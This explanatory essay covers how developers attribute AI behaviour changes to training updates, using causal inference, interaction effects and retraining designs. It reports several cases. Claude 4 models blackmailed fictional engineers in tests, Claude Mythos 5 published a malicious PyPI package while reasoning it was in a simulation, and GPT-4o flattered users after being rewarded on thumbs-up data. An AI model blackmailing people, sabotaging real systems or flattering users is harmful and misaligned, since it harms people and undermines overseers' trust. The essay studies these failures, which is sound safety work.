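The test can't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, because each user got either all of the changes or none. Among users whose model had the memory change, the probability of also having the thumbs data was 1, so overlap fails. Suppose the new version gives sycophantic replies 15 percentage points more often. The thumbs data might have added all 15 points, or it might have removed 5 while the other changes added 20. Ten million more users would make the 15-point estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out either possibility. They also wouldn't average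 out random variation between training seeds, because each version comes from a single training run.

OpenAI's test had a separate problem with its outcomes, which were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. A flattering model can do well on all three. The test may therefore have correctly estimated the effect on users' approval, but OpenAI was wrong to treat approval as a sign of good behaviour. The thumbs data had also been used as a reward in training, so the training had pushed the model towards a good result on that outcome.

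An A/B test can measure the effect of one change if the developer first trains a version without it and then randomly assigns users to the two versions. The extra expense comes from training that version rather than from running the test.

### When users choose the model themselves

Companies have far more ordinary usage logs than randomised data. In these logs users have often picked the model themselves. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. In coding, a difficult project may influence both which assistant a programmer uses and whether the assistant's fix works:

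choice of model ← user's tastes and task → rating

This can mislead badly. In an invented example, half of all users like flattery, and the new version flatters in 20% of its replies, compared with 5% for the old one.

| | Users who like flattery | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up for a flattering reply | 90% | 20% |
| Thumbs-up for a plain reply | 70% | 50% |
| Share who choose the new version | 80% | 20% |

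In the logs, the new version gets a thumbs-up 68% of the time and the old one 53%, an apparent gain of 15 points. The rate would be 59% if everyone used the new version and 59.75% if everyone used the old one. The new version therefore lowers the rate by 0.75 points, and the apparent gain comes entirely from which users chose each version.

Jin and Syrgkanis combine a small randomised experiment with replay, in which the developer gives each model the same stored prompts and records its replies. Let r(x, m) be the average rating of reply m to prompt x in the experiment. They prove that the value of model a, meaning the average rating it would get if everyone used it, is

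μ(a) = E[r(X, M)],

where X is a random prompt and M is the reply that model a gives to it. In the example, the experiment gives flattering replies an average of 55%, since users of both kinds are equally likely to receive them, and plain replies an average of 60%. The new version's value is then 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 60 = 59%, and the old version's is 0.05 × 55 + 0.95 × 60 = 59.75%.

The proof requires the replayed replies to resemble both those users would have received and those the experiment covered. Ratings must mean the same thing in both settings, and the prompts must come from the same population. The model may affect the rating only through its reply, and the user's hidden tastes must not affect the reply once the prompt and the model are fixed. Jin and Syrgkanis limit the result to single replies because, in a long conversation, a user's tastes shape the later messages and therefore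 the later replies. ChatGPT's memory would cause the same problem unless the developer counted the stored memory as part of the prompt, so the result fits the GPT-4o case poorly.

The theorem does not use the logs. For a model that was in the experiment, even replay isn't strictly necessary, because the average rating among users assigned to that model already estimates its value. Replay makes the estimate more precise, since one user's rating of a flattering reply helps estimate the value of every model that flatters. Logs can also improve precision. In a test on news summaries, Jin and Syrgkanis measured how far the recommended model fell short of the best one. With 20 randomised ratings, the average shortfall was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that added 2,000 log entries. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121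 against 0.0128. They built these logs and experiments by resampling real model outputs, so the figures are weak evidence of how confounded a real company's logs are.

### Goblins, blackmail and a malicious package

Developers published several more investigations of this kind in 2026. One found no fault in the training at all. In March and April, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

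| Change | In place |
|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April |

These changes overlapped only in part and affected different users, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. But their dates were staggered, so only one change was active for some weeks, which makes the causes easier to separate than in the GPT-4o case. Engineers could also easily test the instructions by deleting one line at a time and rerunning the same model. In one evaluation, the instruction to write shorter replies caused a 3% drop. A developer should rule out such changes before looking for a cause in training, where testing each deletion would require training a new model.

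In OpenAI's next case, the change did come from training. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. This figure alone doesn't show that training was responsible, because users chose the personality and its instructions asked for playful language.

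The company then compared pairs of outputs for the same training task, one with a creature word and one without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature version higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is much better evidence, because the task is the same in both outputs and no user chose between them. However, an output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured those.

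The habit also appeared without the Nerdy instructions, which was the hardest part to explain. OpenAI found that mentions without the instructions grew during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them, and concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. But anything else in the same training run that favoured creature words would have produced the same pattern. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post about the episode, puts the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at −3.2% under the default personality and +3,881.4% under the Nerdy one. If those figures are right, the habit had hardly spread to ordinary users by then.

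The evidence from GPT-5.5 is more persuasive. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing them. This fits OpenAI's account of a loop in which one model's rewarded outputs become training data for later models. The company has since removed the reward and filtered the data. If the goblins disappear, that will confirm that the reward and the data were together responsible, but it won't show how much each contributed. Training two copies of one checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would have measured the reward's effect directly.

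Anthropic ran a comparison of that kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during misconfigured security tests. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and looked for a cause in the training data without finding a single one.

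Anthropic did suspect one cause, a difference in training between two versions of Mythos 5 that it had made during development. The first version was trained on impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure. The second was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Anthropic released the second version because staff found it more usable. The test results could not separate the effect of removing the tasks from the effect of adding the penalty, or either effect from chance.

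After the incidents, Anthropic compared the released model with a new branch trained on a broader set of tasks like the few it had left out. Both started from the same checkpoint, midway through reinforcement learning, so differences in earlier training can't explain the gap between them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe bias, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the new branch 2.8. But because the new branch's set of tasks was broader, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out those few. The "12 seeds" also appear to be test scenarios rather than repeated training runs. Anthropic concludes that leaving out the tasks "likely did contribute" to the model's misalignment, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

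Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used retraining to investigate why the earlier Claude 4 models had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests. They considered three explanations: rewards that accidentally encouraged such behaviour, a side effect of training for other abilities, and safety training with too few examples of a model acting on its own. They favour the last, partly because training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour in such tests. But the stories might have helped even if a faulty reward had taught the models to blackmail, because a treatment can reduce a behaviour without reversing its cause. The researchers also observed that misalignment fell during reinforcement learning even without the new data. This is more direct evidence against the first two explanations, but it doesn't exclude them, because helpful rewards could have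 outweighed a harmful one.

A developer can also measure the effect of a dataset before using it in a released model. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small share of data that rewards traits such as honesty to an otherwise standard mix. They compared the result with a model trained without that data, from the same starting point and with the same amount of computation. The treated model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks. The 53 results are not independent, because the same models were used for every benchmark, but the comparison isolates the effect of the new data from the rest of the recipe. When they tested resistance to harmful fine-tuning, however, the comparison model had been through no reinforcement learning at all. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, its lower resistance could therefore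 come from missing either the new data or reinforcement learning in general.

### Two updates that interact

OpenAI theorised that changes to GPT-4o which looked beneficial individually had combined to make it flatter users. Reinforcement learning can easily produce such a result. Suppose the main reward takes 10 points off a flattering reply, and each of two updates adds 6. Flattery still loses 4 points with either update alone, but it gains 2 with both, so training begins to favour it.

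Let the rates of sycophantic replies be as follows:

| | Without update B | With update B |
|---|---|---|
| Without update A | 5% | 6% |
| With update A | 6% | 20% |

If the effects added up, the model with both updates would have a rate of 7%. The actual rate is 20%, so the interaction is 20 − 6 − 6 + 5 = 13 points. An interaction remains even if the effects are treated as proportional, since two increases of a fifth would give only 7.2%.

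In the notation of König and colleagues, the effect of update A depends on the recipe ψ, and is +1 point for the old recipe and +14 points for a recipe that already includes B. The question "How much of the sycophancy did A cause?" therefore has several answers, depending on what the person asking wants to do.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would adding A to the old model do? | 6 − 5 | +1 point |
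| What would removing A from the new model do? | 6 − 20 | −14 points |
| What did the release as a whole do? | 20 − 5 | +15 points |
| How can we divide the 15 points between A and B? | (1 + 14) / 2 | 7.5 points each |

The last row is the Shapley share, which is an update's average contribution across every order in which the updates could be added. A contributes 1 point if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its share is 7.5. The shares always add up to the total effect, which is 15 points here, whereas the effects of removing each update add up to 28. But adding or removing A would not change the rate by 7.5 points. An engineer deciding which update to withdraw should use the 14-point effect, and one deciding whether A is safe to add to an older product without B should use the 1-point effect.

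The shares also depend on how the developer lists the updates. Suppose B consists of two parts that have no effect unless both are present. If the developer lists them separately, A's share falls from 7.5 to 5.3 points, although none of the models has changed. A company that used Shapley shares to assign blame would reward teams for splitting their work into more entries. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025), which estimates the effects of whole training stages, warns against treating such estimates as proof of individual fault, because each stage may reflect many earlier choices about data and infrastructure.

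Experiments that remove one component at a time are easy to misread in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues built a dataset of advice on ethical dilemmas in several steps, and a model trained on it misbehaved about 1% of the time. The rate was 2% without the step that rewrote the prompts and 19% without the step that rewrote the answers. They credit the rewriting of answers with a 19-fold reduction. That is correct when all the other steps are in place, but the experiment doesn't show how much rewriting the answers would help without them.

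### Did the update cause this particular reply?

Suppose a user of the new model gets a sycophantic reply and acts on it. An average effect of 15 points doesn't settle whether the old model would have replied differently. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity for such questions. With X = 1 for the new model and Y = 1 for a sycophantic reply, it is

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1),

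the chance that the reply would not have been sycophantic under the old model, given that it was under the new one. Lawsuits about responsibility often turn on this quantity, as *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023) notes.

Even a perfect experiment generally gives only a range for the probability of necessity (PN). Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 20 lead to a sycophantic reply from the new model and 5 from the old one. If the old model's 5 are all among the new model's 20, the update is responsible for the other 15, and PN is 75%. If none are, the update is responsible for all 20, and PN is 100%. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive bounds of this kind and show when they shrink to a single value. In this example, PN is exactly 75% if the update never prevented a sycophantic reply.

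For update A alone, we compare 20% with 6%, so its PN is between 70% and 100%, and the range for B is the same. Both updates can be necessary for the same reply, so these probabilities needn't add up to 100%. Pearl's probability of sufficiency is the chance that a reply that was fine under the old model would have been sycophantic under the new one. For the whole release, it is between 15/95 and 20/95, or roughly 16% to 21%. The release was therefore probably necessary for any given sycophantic reply, but it made only a minority of previously fine replies sycophantic.

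More detailed data can narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, shows for covariates. Suppose half of the prompts ask for personal advice and half are factual:

| Prompts | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 0% | 38% |
| Factual | 10% | 2% |
| All | 5% | 20% |

The old model is never sycophantic about personal advice, so the update is responsible for every sycophantic reply the new model gives on that topic. These make up 38 of every 40 sycophantic replies from the new model, so the lower bound on the overall probability of necessity (PN) rises from 75% to 95%. For a sycophantic reply to a factual prompt, PN could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

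Usage logs can help too, even if they are confounded. Suppose users choose their own version and 22% of all logged replies are sycophantic. Then at least 22% of prompts must lead to a sycophantic reply from at least one version. At most 5% do so with the old version, so at least 17% do so only with the new one. The experiment alone gives a lower bound of 15%. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives the general formula for combining the two sources. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains how partial knowledge of the causal graph can tighten the bounds further.

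Developers have a better option than most courts because they can replay the exact prompt. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 transcript from the point at which the model had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 went ahead on its next turn about 77% of the time, and the later Mythos 5.1 about 15%. If Mythos 5 went ahead at that point, the chance that Mythos 5.1 would not have done so is therefore at least (77 − 15)/77, or about 81%. Anthropic warns that such reruns cover a single turn and start from another model's earlier actions, so Mythos 5.1 might never have reached that point on its own. The calculation also compares the two models as wholes, so it does not show which part of their training made the difference.

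### How many models to train

To attribute a change in behaviour to one of k updates, a developer can add the updates to the old model one at a time, remove them from the new model one at a time, or train a model with every combination of them (a full factorial design).

| Updates | Old model and each update added | New model and each update removed | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 models | 3 models | 4 models |
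| 5 | 6 models | 6 models | 32 models |
| 10 | 11 models | 11 models | 1,024 models |

Leave-one-out retraining, which removes one update at a time, is the least compute-intensive way to find out which updates the developer could withdraw to solve the problem. It often can't show whether two updates interact. In the example it can, because two separate contributions of 14 points would add up to 28 points, more than the released model's whole rate of 20%. But suppose the released model's rate were 40%, and removing either update lowered it to 26%. The old model's rate might then have been 12%, which would mean no interaction, or 25%, which would mean an interaction of 13 points.

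Engineers often look for a faulty software change by reversing half of the recent changes, then half of the suspicious half, and so on. With 16 changes, this takes about four rounds. It works if one change is at fault, but not if two changes, A and B, are harmful only in combination. If A and B fall into different halves, reversing either half lowers the rate to about 6%. The search would then end at A or B, depending on which half the engineers reversed first, and they would believe they had found the only cause.

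Repeating runs to average over seeds changes how the two designs compare in the number of runs they need. At the 36 runs per arm calculated earlier for a 2-point effect, leave-one-out retraining with five updates takes 6 × 36 = 216 runs. As in the design with ten data sources, about 72 runs spread evenly over the 32 combinations would estimate all five average effects equally well. But in the example with two updates, the factorial estimate for A would be 7.5 points, an average over models with and without B, while the effect of withdrawing A from the released model is 14 points. The factorial design needs fewer runs per effect, but leave-one-out retraining estimates the effect of withdrawing an update from the released model, which a developer with a faulty release needs to know first.

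Detecting an interaction in a two-by-two design takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size. Twelve runs, three for each combination, would be enough to detect an interaction as large as 13 points. With more updates, a developer can train a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. For five updates, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to separate the individual effects and all the pairwise interactions, provided that no three updates interact. For ten updates, a standard design of this kind uses 128 of the 1,024.

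If the developer only wants to know whether any of the updates interact, k + 2 models are enough: the old model, the old model with each update added separately, and the new model with all of them. In the example, the separate effects add up to 2 points but the release raised the rate by 15, so some of the updates must have interacted. A company that tests its adjustments separately and then combines them, as OpenAI describes doing, will already have trained most or all of these models. If it had measured sycophancy in each, it could have seen the discrepancy before release with little or no extra training.
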